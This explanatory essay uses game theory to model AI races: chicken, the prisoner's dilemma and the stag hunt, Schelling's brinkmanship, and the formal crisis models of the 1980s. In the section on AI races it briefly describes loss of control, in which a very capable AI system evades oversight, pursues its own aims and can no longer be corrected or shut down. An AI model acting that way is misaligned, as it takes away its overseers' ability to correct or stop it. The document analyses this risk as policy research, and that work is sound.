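# Brinkmanship and competition in risk-taking as models of AI races toward shared disaster

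## Brinkmanship, chicken and races: the ideas the rest needs

Brinkmanship is the deliberate raising of a danger that threatens both sides of a dispute, so that the other side gives way. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea for nuclear crises from 1960 on, and game theorists formalized it in the 1980s. Similar imagery now appears in writing about artificial intelligence. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warn that the two countries, racing for supremacy in AI, risk driving humanity "off a cliff". But rivals can press on toward an outcome they both dread either to frighten each other or because they are in a hurry. A rival who wants to frighten the other side will stop once it gives way, while a rival in a hurry may not care whether the other side is frightened.

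### Two pairs of drivers

The usual story about frightening a rival is the game of chicken. In the version Slantchev (2005) teaches in *Brinkmanship*, two young men drive straight at each other down a narrow road while a crowd watches. The first to swerve is called a wimp and the other gets the glory, but if neither swerves, both die. The danger of a crash is the only reason either driver has to swerve. If both cars had bumpers that made a collision harmless, neither driver could frighten the other into swerving, so nobody could win.

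In a race, the two cars instead drive side by side on a wet road, so close together that a skid by either one would wreck both. Each driver goes fast because the faster car wins. The rain adds danger and helps neither driver, and both would prefer a dry road. The two scenes might look alike to a bystander, because in both, drivers who could slow down don't, and a crash that nobody wants becomes more likely.

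The drivers on the narrow road run a chosen risk, which a player creates because the rival fears it. The drivers in the rain run a by-product risk. It comes with something the player wants for other reasons, such as speed, and the player would remove it if they could do so without giving anything up. By-product risk also arises outside races. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram models states that invest in conventional forces for military strength and thereby change the likelihood of an accidental nuclear exchange.

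Brinkmanship in the strict sense requires a risk that is chosen and that threatens both parties. Slantchev calls it extortion, not brinkmanship, when the person making the threat is perfectly safe. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven’t Got But One More Day'*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, say the brinkman must create enough risk to deter the adversary but no more than he can accept himself. The drivers in the rain don't have to judge how much risk to create, because they want no rain at all.

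### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. The players in a game may be people, companies or governments. Each player chooses a move, and each combination of moves gives every player a payoff, a number that is higher the more the player likes the result. The games below have two players, each of whom can either hold back or press on.

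A player's best response is the move that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a combination of moves in which each player is making a best response, so neither could do better by changing only their own move. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it isn't necessarily good for the players. A game can also have more than one equilibrium.

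Three quantities describe what the players stand to gain and lose. W is the gain from winning, L is the loss from yielding or losing, and C is the loss from disaster. The running example sets W = 1, L = 1 and C = 19, so a winner gets 1, a loser gets −1, and in a disaster everybody gets −19. These values are chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. Nobody has measured how much worse a nuclear war is than losing a crisis, and any serious figure would be far above 19. The important assumption is that C exceeds L, because a shared disaster is an outcome that every player ranks below losing the contest.

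A player who ranks disaster as the worst outcome can still rationally accept a small chance of it rather than lose. With these payoffs, a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that means a loss of 19 is an expected loss of 0.38, which is less than the certain loss of 1.

### Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The game of chicken gets its name from the narrow-road example. In each cell of the table, the first number is your payoff and the second is your rival's.

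| Chicken | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **You press on** | 1, −1 | −19, −19 |

From best to worst, a player's outcomes are pressing on alone, both holding back, holding back alone, and both pressing on. If the rival presses on, the player does better by yielding (−1) than by pressing on too (−19). If the rival yields, the player does better by pressing on. So the game has two equilibria in which one player wins and the other gives way, and the payoffs don't determine which player yields. Slantchev points out that if both drivers knew in advance who would swerve, that driver might as well not turn up. A real contest needs some doubt about whether the other side will yield.

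In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. With the running values, each presses on with probability 1/19, or about 5 per cent. At that probability, pressing on and holding back give the rival the same expected payoff, so neither player can gain by changing the odds. Both press on, and crash, in an average of one play in 361. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the probability of pressing on falls to 1/190, but it never reaches zero, so even careful players who dread the crash can end up in it.

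Now change one number in the table. Suppose that when both press on there is no disaster, only waste, and each loses 0.5.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **You press on** | 1, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, a supplement to a world politics textbook, notes that this ranking is the same as in chicken, except that the two worst outcomes are swapped. If the rival presses on, you now do better by pressing on too, rather than holding back as in chicken, because −0.5 beats −1. If the rival holds back, you still do better by pressing on, because 1 beats 0. Game theorists call pressing on a dominant move here because it is best whatever the other side does. Both players therefore press on and get −0.5 each, although they would each have got 0 if both had held back.

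The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested accomplices. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out a game with this structure on two colleagues in early 1950, while working for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about the prisoners. International relations scholars have long used the game to describe arms races, in which each side builds weapons whatever the other does and neither ends up safer.

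The game becomes a stag hunt if the loss from pressing on together stays at 0.5 but each player gains 2 when both hold back, which is more than either could get by winning alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **You press on** | 1, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Here each player does best by matching the rival. There are two equilibria, one where both press on and one where both hold back, and both players prefer the second. In the original story, which goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Norton's example from international politics is closer to AI races. Two states keep troops at their common border, where an accident could start a fight that neither wants. Each would gladly pull back if the other did, but neither wants to be the only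 one to do so.

The obstacle is a lack of trust. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is the better bet as long as you think the chance that the rival will hold back too is above one in three. The threshold is higher with some other payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives each hunter 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and nothing for hunting the stag alone, so a hunter needs to be more than 75 per cent sure of the partner before going after the stag.

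The three games differ most in what a show of determination can achieve. In chicken, the best response to a rival who is certain to press on is to yield, so a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it in time and can still steer. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the best response to such a rival is to press on as well, so the same tactic fails. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, matches brinkmanship with chicken, races for new capabilities with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, but which game fits a situation depends on what the players stand to lose.

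### Danger that builds up over time

In the table for chicken, disaster is certain once both sides press on. In most crises and races, pressing on instead creates a risk of disaster that continues for days or years. The hazard rate measures this risk as the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet.

Suppose a crisis carries a hazard rate of 1 per cent a day. The chance of getting through thirty days is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 74 per cent, so the chance of disaster is about 26 per cent. This is less than 30 per cent because each later day adds risk only if disaster has not already happened. If the hazard is continuous, with a constant rate *h*, the chance of disaster by time *t* is 1 − e<sup>−*ht*</sup>, which gives nearly the same answer.

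With C = 19, each player's expected loss on the first day is 0.19. Over five days, the chance of disaster is 4.9 per cent and the expected loss is 0.93. Over six days, the expected loss rises to 1.11, which is more than a player loses by yielding at the outset. Holding out for six days can still make sense, because the rival may give up first and leave you with the prize. But a player who holds out for six days and then yields has risked disaster and gained nothing.

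The effect of haste on total risk can also be hard to judge, because going faster raises the hazard rate but shortens the exposure. A ten-minute drive at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a minute carries a total risk of about 1 per cent. At twice the speed, the drive takes five minutes. If the hazard rate doubles, the total risk stays at about 1 per cent. If the rate quadruples, as it might well on a wet road, the total risk doubles to about 2 per cent.

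### What an AI race is

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be first to build much more capable AI, and their haste reduces safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes competitive pressure that leads developers to deploy AI unsafely, although this is in nobody's interest. The prize most often named is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some people expect whichever country gets there first to dominate the world.

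People disagree about who is racing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete to build the most capable systems, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that this contest, among firms based mostly in the United States, is the only real race to AGI. American politicians more often mean a race against China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on relations with China recommended pursuing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

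The evidence that China is running the same race is weaker. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly the government's priorities. Liu and Widder (2026) were still asking how real the race was in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* in November 2026, as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to continue their talks on AI at a summit in Shenzhen. Even if there is no race, a government may rush because it wrongly believes a rival is close behind.

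The shared disaster in these discussions is usually loss of control, in which a very capable system pursues its own aims and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. The second International AI Safety Report treats this as a serious possibility. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes the report as the work of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. As Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes it, loss of control could happen if systems became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

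Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control alongside two older dangers of arms races, war and being overtaken by a rival. Being overtaken is L and harms only the loser, whereas loss of control would harm the winner too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this as a race between two states that can end in a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe that ruins both. They let the harm from catastrophe exceed anything a state could gain by winning.

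In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The racers have therefore said publicly that they fear this kind of disaster, but we cannot tell from the statement how large a chance of it each would accept rather than come second.

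## Schelling's account of 1960–1966: how a shared risk becomes a threat

In the 1950s American strategists expected that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon each be able to destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. The two governments would still have disputes, but a threat to start a nuclear war would be hard to believe, because carrying it out would destroy the country that made it. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, calls this a fundamental credibility problem. If both sides can make war worse than losing any dispute, neither should gain bargaining power from its arsenal.

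In a March 1959 lecture, which RAND published in 1968 as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg described ways to make a threat credible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, or put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs out. He can also leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or seem irrational himself.

The United States was already using the first remedy in Europe. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) explains that American troops there served as a trip wire, meant to convince the Russians that a European war would involve the United States whether it wanted to fight or not. A trip wire works against a full-scale invasion but is much less convincing against a small provocation, because few people would expect a government to commit itself to suicide over one.

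### Threatening what you don't control

Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. This threat can work if the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. Schelling words the message as "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." If the threatener has full control, saying that he *may* act admits that he may not, and the opponent will guess that he will prefer to spare himself when the moment comes.

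The threat is believable because of autonomous risk, a chance of disaster that neither side fully controls once a crisis is under way. Disaster might come from a false alarm, a mechanical fault, panic, or a misreading of the other side's intentions. Schelling adds that even an orderly government with cool-headed leaders can't fully predict its own conduct in a crisis, because much depends on who is in the room, which studies are ready, and how a subordinate uses delegated authority. A Soviet leader who felt sure that no American president would choose nuclear war could still fear that a crisis would end in one.

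Schelling's brink is a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, and nobody knows exactly where a foot will slip. Because the footing is uncertain, a climber roped to another can make a threat by taking a few steps down, which endangers both of them without any intention of falling. People tend to imagine the brink instead as a cliff edge where one can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. Two climbers roped together on such an edge couldn't frighten each other, because neither would choose to jump. When Schelling came back to the climbers in *Arms and Influence* (1966), he gave them loose ground, gusts of wind and a tendency to dizziness.

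The tactic requires the climber to have only partial control over the danger. He must be able to create it, and to end or at least reduce it once his partner gives way, or the partner would gain nothing by doing so. But if he could remove the danger whenever he liked, the partner could wait for him to remove it.

Zagare and Slantchev report in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* that the game theorists Oskar Morgenstern and Anatol Rapoport attacked this kind of reasoning as an abuse of their methods. They also cite the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who saw a persistent tension in the period's strategic writing because the same people treated nuclear war as absurd and the threat of it as useful. Schelling's argument removes the outright contradiction, because the danger of war can be real even if nobody chooses it. Whether governments lose control in the way he described is an empirical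 question, and Powell notes that Schelling offered no systematic evidence that they do, although he used the Cuban missile crisis as an illustration.

### Chess with a disaster rule

*Arms and Influence* explains the logic by changing the rules of chess. In addition to the usual outcomes, the game can end in disaster, which is worse for both players than losing. This happens as soon as a knight of one colour and the queen of the other are both across the centre line of the board.

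If White's knight crosses first, Black keeps the queen at home, because sending it across would immediately end the game in disaster. White gains an advantage, but competent players never bring about the disaster. Because the disaster is certain and follows from a deliberate move, it works like an ordinary rule that a queen may not cross after an enemy knight. A good player therefore crosses first, leaving the opponent with the last clear chance to avoid the disaster.

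Schelling then adds a die, which the referee rolls when the knight and the opposing queen are both across. If it shows a one, both players suffer the disaster. Otherwise play continues, and the referee rolls again after the next move if both pieces are still across.

Black can now send the queen over even though White's knight crossed first. The move risks disaster but doesn't make it certain, and White has to decide whether the knight's position is worth another roll of the die. Both players face the same risk, so the advantage goes to the one who will tolerate it longer. Schelling called this kind of contest a competition in risk-taking.

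Suppose next that Black's own pieces hem the queen in after she has crossed, so that she can't get back. This would be a blunder in ordinary chess, but here it helps Black. White can see that only the knight's retreat will stop the dice, so White has to withdraw. The tactic can fail in the same ways as throwing out the steering wheel. If both pieces were stuck, the referee would go on rolling, and the chance of disaster would reach 84 per cent after ten rolls.

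If both sides can still retreat, creating a shared danger doesn't determine who wins. Schelling concedes that the opponent may stay put, hoping that the player who created the danger will back down first. But that player is still better off than before he acted, when he was losing by default.

### How much risk is worth running

A single roll has a one in six chance of disaster, or about 17 per cent. Over three rolls the chance is 1 − (5/6)<sup>3</sup>, or about 42 per cent. Whether a player should accept such odds depends on what winning, yielding and disaster are worth.

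Suppose you are sure that the rival will give way in the end, and that standing firm until then carries a total risk of disaster *r*. You win W with probability 1 − *r* and lose C with probability *r*. If you yield now, you lose L for certain. Standing firm is the better choice when

(1 − *r*)W − *r*C > −L,

which rearranges to

*r* < (W + L)/(W + C).

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, the chance of disaster at which you are indifferent between standing firm and yielding. Its numerator is the difference between winning and losing, because a player who stands firm and wins gains the prize and also avoids the loss. In the running example, the critical risk is 2/20, or 10 per cent.

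By this measure, even one roll of an ordinary die is too dangerous. A player who accepts it in order to win has an expected payoff of −2.33, worse than the −1 from yielding. The threat has to be smaller. A twenty-sided die with only one disastrous face carries a 5 per cent risk per roll.

| Rolls before the rival gives way | Chance of disaster, six-sided die | Expected payoff | Chance of disaster, twenty-sided die | Expected payoff |
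|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | −2.33 | 5.0% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 30.6% | −5.11 | 9.8% | −0.95 |
| 3 | 42.1% | −7.43 | 14.3% | −1.85 |

At the start, accepting one or two rolls of the twenty-sided die is better than yielding, but accepting three is not. Once a player has survived two rolls, however, the danger already run no longer counts, and a third roll that is sure to bring victory carries a risk of only 5 per cent. A player who would have refused three rolls at the start can therefore end up taking them one at a time.

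The 10 per cent figure also assumes you are sure that the rival will give way. If there is only an even chance that he will, and you will yield if he doesn't, the expected payoff from standing firm is −19*r*. That is better than −1 only if *r* is below 1/19, or about 5 per cent.

Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. Resolve rises with the value of winning and the loss from giving in (L), and falls as the disaster (C) gets worse. If L rises from 1 to 3, the critical risk doubles to 20 per cent. With L at 1, raising C from 19 to 1,999 cuts the critical risk to 0.1 per cent. If a player thinks losing is as bad as the disaster, so that L equals C, the critical risk is 100 per cent. The critical risk therefore depends heavily on beliefs about L and C that nobody can check. Ellsberg similarly concluded that success in blackmail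 of any kind is an art, beyond the scope of logic, because payoffs and risks are subjective estimates.

### Where the critical risk comes from

The term "critical risk" comes from Ellsberg, who defined it in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), a short RAND paper based on another of his lectures of March 1959. He applied it to a different decision, asking when a government that feared a surprise attack would strike first itself. If the Soviet Union thought an American strike unlikely, it would do better to wait. The Soviet critical risk is the probability of an American strike above which the Soviet Union would do better to attack. The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts* reported the lecture's main warning, that Russia might attack if Khrushchev became convinced there was some probability of an American first strike.

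A low critical risk is dangerous in this setting because an ambiguous radar signal could then be enough to make an attack look sensible. Ellsberg wanted the United States to raise the Soviet Union's critical risk by moving American weapons to submarines and other places where a first strike couldn't easily destroy them. He warned against putting unprotected missiles at fixed sites in Europe. They would add a little to the force that deterred a Soviet attack, but they would also make being struck first much worse for the Soviet Union, and so make the Soviets quicker to attack.

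The version that matters for brinkmanship, in which a player chooses between standing firm and yielding, appeared the same year in chapter 7 of Schelling's book. There he works out how likely a threatened disaster must be before the threatened side prefers to comply. He sets the payoff from complying at 0, the gain from defying the threat safely at 1 and the loss from disaster at X, and finds that the probability must exceed 1/(1 + X). In the running example, defying safely is 2 better than yielding and disaster is 18 worse. Dividing both by 2 to match Schelling's scale gives X = 9, so the threshold is again one in ten.

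Zagare and Slantchev write that an elementary decision model from Ellsberg's 1959 lectures heavily influenced the whole group of crisis theorists, including Schelling, Glenn Snyder and Robert Jervis. Schelling credits Snyder with pointing out, in a January 1959 research paper, that a limited war deters partly by raising the risk of a general one. Powell refers readers to Jervis and to *Conflict among Nations*, Snyder's 1977 book with Paul Diesing, for fuller discussions of resolve.

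### Why a smaller threat can be better

The reason for scaling a threat down isn't obvious. Schelling observes that a promise is a burden when it succeeds, because you have to keep it, whereas a threat is a burden when it fails. If you threaten to blow us both up with a grenade when tear gas would have been enough, and I comply, you lose nothing by having threatened more than you needed to.

But threats sometimes fail because you have misjudged the rival, the message doesn't get through, or the rival can't do what you ask. If a threat of any size has a one in five chance of failing for such reasons, then with the running values, threatening certain disaster has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−19) = −3, which is worse than giving in. Threatening a just over 10 per cent chance of disaster still gives the rival reason to comply, and your expected payoff is about 0.24. Any chance between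 10 and 44 per cent is better for you than giving in, and the lowest that still gives the rival reason to comply is best.

Schelling admits that he is making a special assumption that the chance of failure is the same whatever the size of the threat. He compares this to assuming that burglars either steal for money and will be deterred by a high enough risk of prison, or steal for fun and can't be deterred at all. If burglars instead vary by degrees, a bigger threat deters more of them, and the smallest workable threat may no longer be the best.

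Sometimes the threat is dangerous even if the opponent means to comply. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe the threat until the car speeds up. Once it does, both are at risk for as long as the hitchhiker takes to understand and obey. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have nothing to threaten with.

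The driver wants to make the hitchhiker do something, which is harder than stopping him from doing something. I can keep your car from passing by parking mine across the road and leaving you to decide whether to collide. To make you move, I often have to start the punishment and keep it going until you act. If the punishment is a disaster for both of us, it would be senseless to make it certain, but it may make sense to create a small risk of it. In Schelling's example, we are in a rowing boat and I want you to row. If I say that I'll tip us both into the water unless you do, you won't believe me, but if I start rocking the boat, you may well pick up the oars.

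Schelling describes the ideal instrument as a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and if an unlucky number comes up, the box sets off a general war. Its owner shows the Russians that it will run until they meet his demands and that he can do nothing to stop it. The tactic may be safer the more automatic the box is, because the Russians then have less reason to hold out and test his nerve. The chance of war on each spin has to be small, because the danger begins as soon as the box is running. At a risk of 1 per cent a week, the cumulative risk reaches 9.6 per cent after ten weeks and 10.5 per cent after eleven. An owner whose critical risk is 10 per cent would start the box only if he expected an answer within ten weeks.

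### Limited war and the road hog

A government does not need a special device to create a risk of all-out war if ordinary military action already carries a risk of escalation. According to Schelling, a limited war threatens the enemy with casualties and lost territory, but it also exposes both sides to a greater danger of all-out war. If a government threatens certain all-out war and the enemy advances anyway, the government must start that war or lose its credibility. If it threatened only a one in twenty chance of all-out war, it can carry out the threat and still have a nineteen in twenty chance of avoiding that war.

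This gives a small force a use that has little to do with winning battles. Schelling argues that the threat of a limited war may be potent even if the side making it doesn't expect to win. He imagines replacing a single trip wire with a series of them, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of a general war rises as the enemy advances from one to the next. A side that is losing a limited war may want the risk of escalation to stay moderate but above zero, contrary to the usual advice to make sure the war stays limited.

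Escalation risk can arise even if nobody wants it. When tension rises, both governments put their forces on alert for good defensive reasons, and the alerts make a false alarm more dangerous. Schelling writes that the resulting threat may be a "by-product of other actions" that a government has strong reasons to take. It can restrain an opponent even if the government has never thought of it as a threat. The danger may have been real even if the crisis ends peacefully.

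In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argues that limited war raises the risk of general war whether or not anyone intends it to, and that "since it is a consequence, it can also be a purpose." A government may send troops to hold a town and accept the added danger, or send them because the danger will alarm its opponent, and it may well have both motives at once.

A footnote in the same book illustrates the distinction with driving. People who drive accept some risk of a collision as a by-product of ordinary travel. A driver who hogs the road to intimidate others has chosen that risk as a way to make them give way. A company that shortens its safety tests to release an AI model sooner looks like the ordinary driver, since its lead would be worth at least as much if the model were perfectly safe. It would be like the road hog only if it took the risk so that its rivals would see the danger and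 drop out.

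## The formal models of the 1980s: who backs down and how likely disaster is

Each of Schelling's chess players must decide how long to keep rolling the die, and the answer depends on when the other will retreat. A player can use the critical risk to decide what to do, given a guess about the rival. In the 1980s, game theorists began to solve for both players' behaviour at once, so they could calculate the chance of disaster instead of assuming it.

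### A war of attrition with a shared danger

The simplest such model is a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer losses or run a risk until one yields. Dixit and colleagues treat the Cuban missile crisis as a war of attrition, a game of chicken played in real time.

Two players with the stakes of the running example (W = 1, L = 1, C = 19) are in a crisis with a constant hazard rate *h*, and either can yield at any moment.

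As in chicken, there are equilibria in which everyone expects one player never to yield, so the other yields at once and nobody runs any risk. When neither player has that advantage, neither can have a predictable quitting time. If you knew that your rival would give up on the fourth day, you would wait until the fifth, and a rival who foresaw this would do better to give up at the start. So each player must yield at a random time. Let *k* be the chance per unit of time that the rival yields, given that the crisis is still going.

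Now compare yielding at once with waiting a moment longer. If the rival yields in that moment, you get W instead of −L, an improvement of W + L. If disaster strikes, you get −C instead of −L, which is worse by C − L. Waiting therefore brings an expected gain of *k*(W + L) per unit of time and an expected loss of *h*(C − L). If the gain were larger you would never leave, and if the loss were larger you would leave immediately. You are willing to do either only when the two are equal:

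*k* = *h*(C − L)/(W + L).

With the running numbers, *k* is 9*h*, so at a hazard rate of 1 per cent a day, each player yields at a rate of 9 per cent a day.

The crisis can end because you yield, because the rival yields or because disaster strikes. The chance that disaster comes first is its share of the combined rate:

*h*/(2*k* + *h*) = (W + L)/(2C + W − L).

The hazard rate cancels out, so the result does not depend on how fast the danger builds up. With the running numbers, it is 2/38, or about 5 per cent.

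| Hazard rate per day | Cost of disaster (C) | Rate at which each player yields, per day | Average length of crisis | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19 | 4.5% | 10.5 days | 5.3% |
| 1% | 19 | 9% | 5.3 days | 5.3% |
| 2% | 19 | 18% | 2.6 days | 5.3% |
| 1% | 39 | 19% | 2.6 days | 2.6% |

Doubling the hazard rate halves the length of the crisis but does not change the chance of disaster. Raising the loss from disaster, C, from 19 to 39 lowers that chance from 1/19 to 1/39, because players with more to lose give up sooner. The expected damage is 1 in both cases, so the players are no better off.

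The players expect to gain nothing from the contest, because the risk of disaster offsets the whole value of winning. Each is indifferent between yielding at the outset and staying in, so the expected payoff from staying in is −1, the same as from yielding immediately.

If both players have a critical risk *R*, the chance of disaster is *R*/(2 − *R*), or slightly more than half of *R*. For example, if each player would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent to be sure of winning, they face a risk of a little over 5 per cent, and neither is sure of winning.

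### The neutrality of escalation

Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, named this kind of result the neutrality of escalation. His version doesn't require a constant hazard rate. As Powell explains in his 2003 article, Nalebuff showed that how danger builds up over a crisis makes no difference to the total risk in equilibrium. Because states care about risk rather than time, they drop out sooner if danger builds up faster, and the two effects offset each other.

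The argument above also holds when the hazard rate changes over time. If the danger triples overnight, the rate at which each player yields triples too, and if there is a lull in which nothing can go wrong, nobody has a reason to yield until it ends. A more dangerous crisis therefore ends sooner, but the chances of disaster and of each player backing down stay the same.

In the model, if better radar halves the rate of false alarms, both governments respond by holding out twice as long, so the chance that the crisis ends in war stays the same. A brinkman who speeds up the danger resolves the crisis sooner but gives neither side an advantage.

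Neutrality depends on the players being able to fine-tune the total risk by leaving slightly earlier or later. Suppose instead that they take turns, and that a player who refuses to yield must take a step with a fixed chance of disaster. Suppose also that both players yield with the same probability at every turn. With steps of 1 per cent, the chance of disaster in the running example is 4.8 per cent, close to the earlier answer. With steps of 5 per cent, it falls to 2.8 per cent. Once a step carries more than 10 per cent, the critical risk, neither player will take it even to win for certain, so whoever has to move first gives in. Larger steps make this crisis safer, but they also leave a government without a threat small enough to use.

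Neutrality also fails, in the opposite direction, if the danger continues after a player yields. Suppose it takes two days to recall the ships and stand down the bombers. The players yield at the same rate as before, because the delay reduces the stakes equally on both sides of their calculation. But every crisis now includes two days of unavoidable danger. Faster escalation therefore raises the total chance of disaster, from about 7 per cent at a hazard rate of 1 per cent a day to about 14 per cent at 5 per cent a day.

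The speed of escalation still makes no difference when each side has to guess at the other's willingness to run risks, as in Nalebuff's model. But private information about resolve does change the amount of risk. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent (1/19) in the war of attrition between two players who know that they are both at 10 per cent. The neutrality result is therefore more general than the 1/19 figure, which assumes that the players know each other's resolve.

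Finally, neutrality depends on why the players stay. In a war of attrition they stay only to outlast each other, so they quit sooner when the danger is greater. The drivers racing on the wet road stay until they reach the finish, so heavier rain doesn't shorten the time they spend at risk.

### Powell's crisis game

When the players' stakes differ, the war of attrition gives a strange result, in which the player who cares more about winning is more likely to give way. Suppose winning is worth 5 to your rival instead of 1, which raises the rival's critical risk from 10 to 25 per cent, and you both know it. The rival now needs less encouragement to stay in. Your rate of yielding is the one that keeps the rival indifferent between staying in and yielding, so it falls from 9*h* to 3*h*. The rival's own rate stays at 9*h*, which makes the rival three times as likely as you to give way. You win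 69 per cent of the time, the rival wins 23 per cent, and the other 8 per cent ends in disaster.

Most people who had written about resolve expected the most resolute state to prevail. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, observed that several analyses of mutually assured destruction (MAD) had reached this conclusion. He thought that uncertainty was essential to crises and that earlier game-theoretic work had mostly left it out, so he built a model around it that was simple enough to solve. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), he made both states uncertain about each other.

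The two states move in turn. The challenger first decides whether to dispute the status quo. If it does, the defender can yield, escalate or launch an all-out attack. If the defender escalates, the challenger has the same three options, and so on. An attack brings certain retaliation, so no state that ranks disaster last will choose it. Escalating creates an autonomous risk of disaster, which rises with each step. Each state knows its own resolve but not its rival's. To keep the mathematics manageable, Powell gave each state one of two possible levels of resolve and let the risk rise so quickly that a crisis could last only a few rounds.

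In an equilibrium of such a game, each state makes the best moves available given its beliefs about its rival. It updates those beliefs based on what the rival does, such as issuing a challenge or refusing to back down.

Without uncertainty, there would be no crises. Because the risk keeps rising, each state can work out in advance which of them will reach its limit first. That state gains nothing by running risks before it gives in, so it gives in at once or doesn't start the dispute. In his 2003 article, Powell adds that the states needn't know each other's exact resolve, as long as they know whose is greater.

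A small example with the running numbers shows the effect of uncertainty. It is simpler than Powell's models but works the same way. States are either hesitant, with W = 1 and a critical risk of 10 per cent, or determined, with W = 5 and a critical risk of 25 per cent. For both, L is 1 and C is 19, and a challenger who leaves the status quo alone gets 0.

| Step | Who moves | Choice | Chance of disaster if the player goes on |
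|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Challenger | Accept the status quo or challenge it | None |
| 2 | Defender | Yield or escalate | 5% |
| 3 | Challenger | Yield or escalate | 15% |
| 4 | Defender | Yield or escalate | 30% |

The game is easiest to solve backward from step 4, where every defender yields because a 30 per cent risk of disaster is too much even for a determined one. At step 3 a determined challenger therefore escalates, knowing it will win unless disaster strikes, while a hesitant challenger finds a 15 per cent risk too dangerous and yields. At step 2 the defender doesn't know which type of challenger it faces. If it escalates against a hesitant one, it wins. Against a determined one, it runs a 5 per cent risk, then a 15 per cent risk, and then has to yield anyway. A hesitant defender will escalate only if it puts the chance of a determined challenger below 22 per cent. For a determined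 defender the limit is 58 per cent.

### Why greater resolve can lose

Suppose defenders believe that 60 per cent of potential challengers are determined. That is above both limits, so every defender yields to a challenge. Because challenges always succeed, hesitant states make them too. A hesitant challenger with a critical risk of 10 per cent then beats a determined defender with a critical risk of 25 per cent. The defender can't see that the challenger is less resolved, and it yields because it believes the challenger is probably determined. Powell found in 1987 that the state with weaker resolve can prevail in this way.

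The same example shows how reducing misperception can make a crisis more dangerous, which is one of the findings of the 1988 article. Suppose the challenger is hesitant and the defender determined. As long as the defender thinks the chance of a determined challenger is 60 per cent, it yields and there is no risk of disaster. Better intelligence then lowers its estimate to 40 per cent, which is closer to the truth but below the defender's limit, so the defender escalates. The challenger has meanwhile gone ahead, because it thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the defender is determined and expects most defenders to yield. The chance of disaster is now 5 per cent. If the defender learned the whole truth and the challenger knew it, the challenger would not start a challenge and there would again be no risk.

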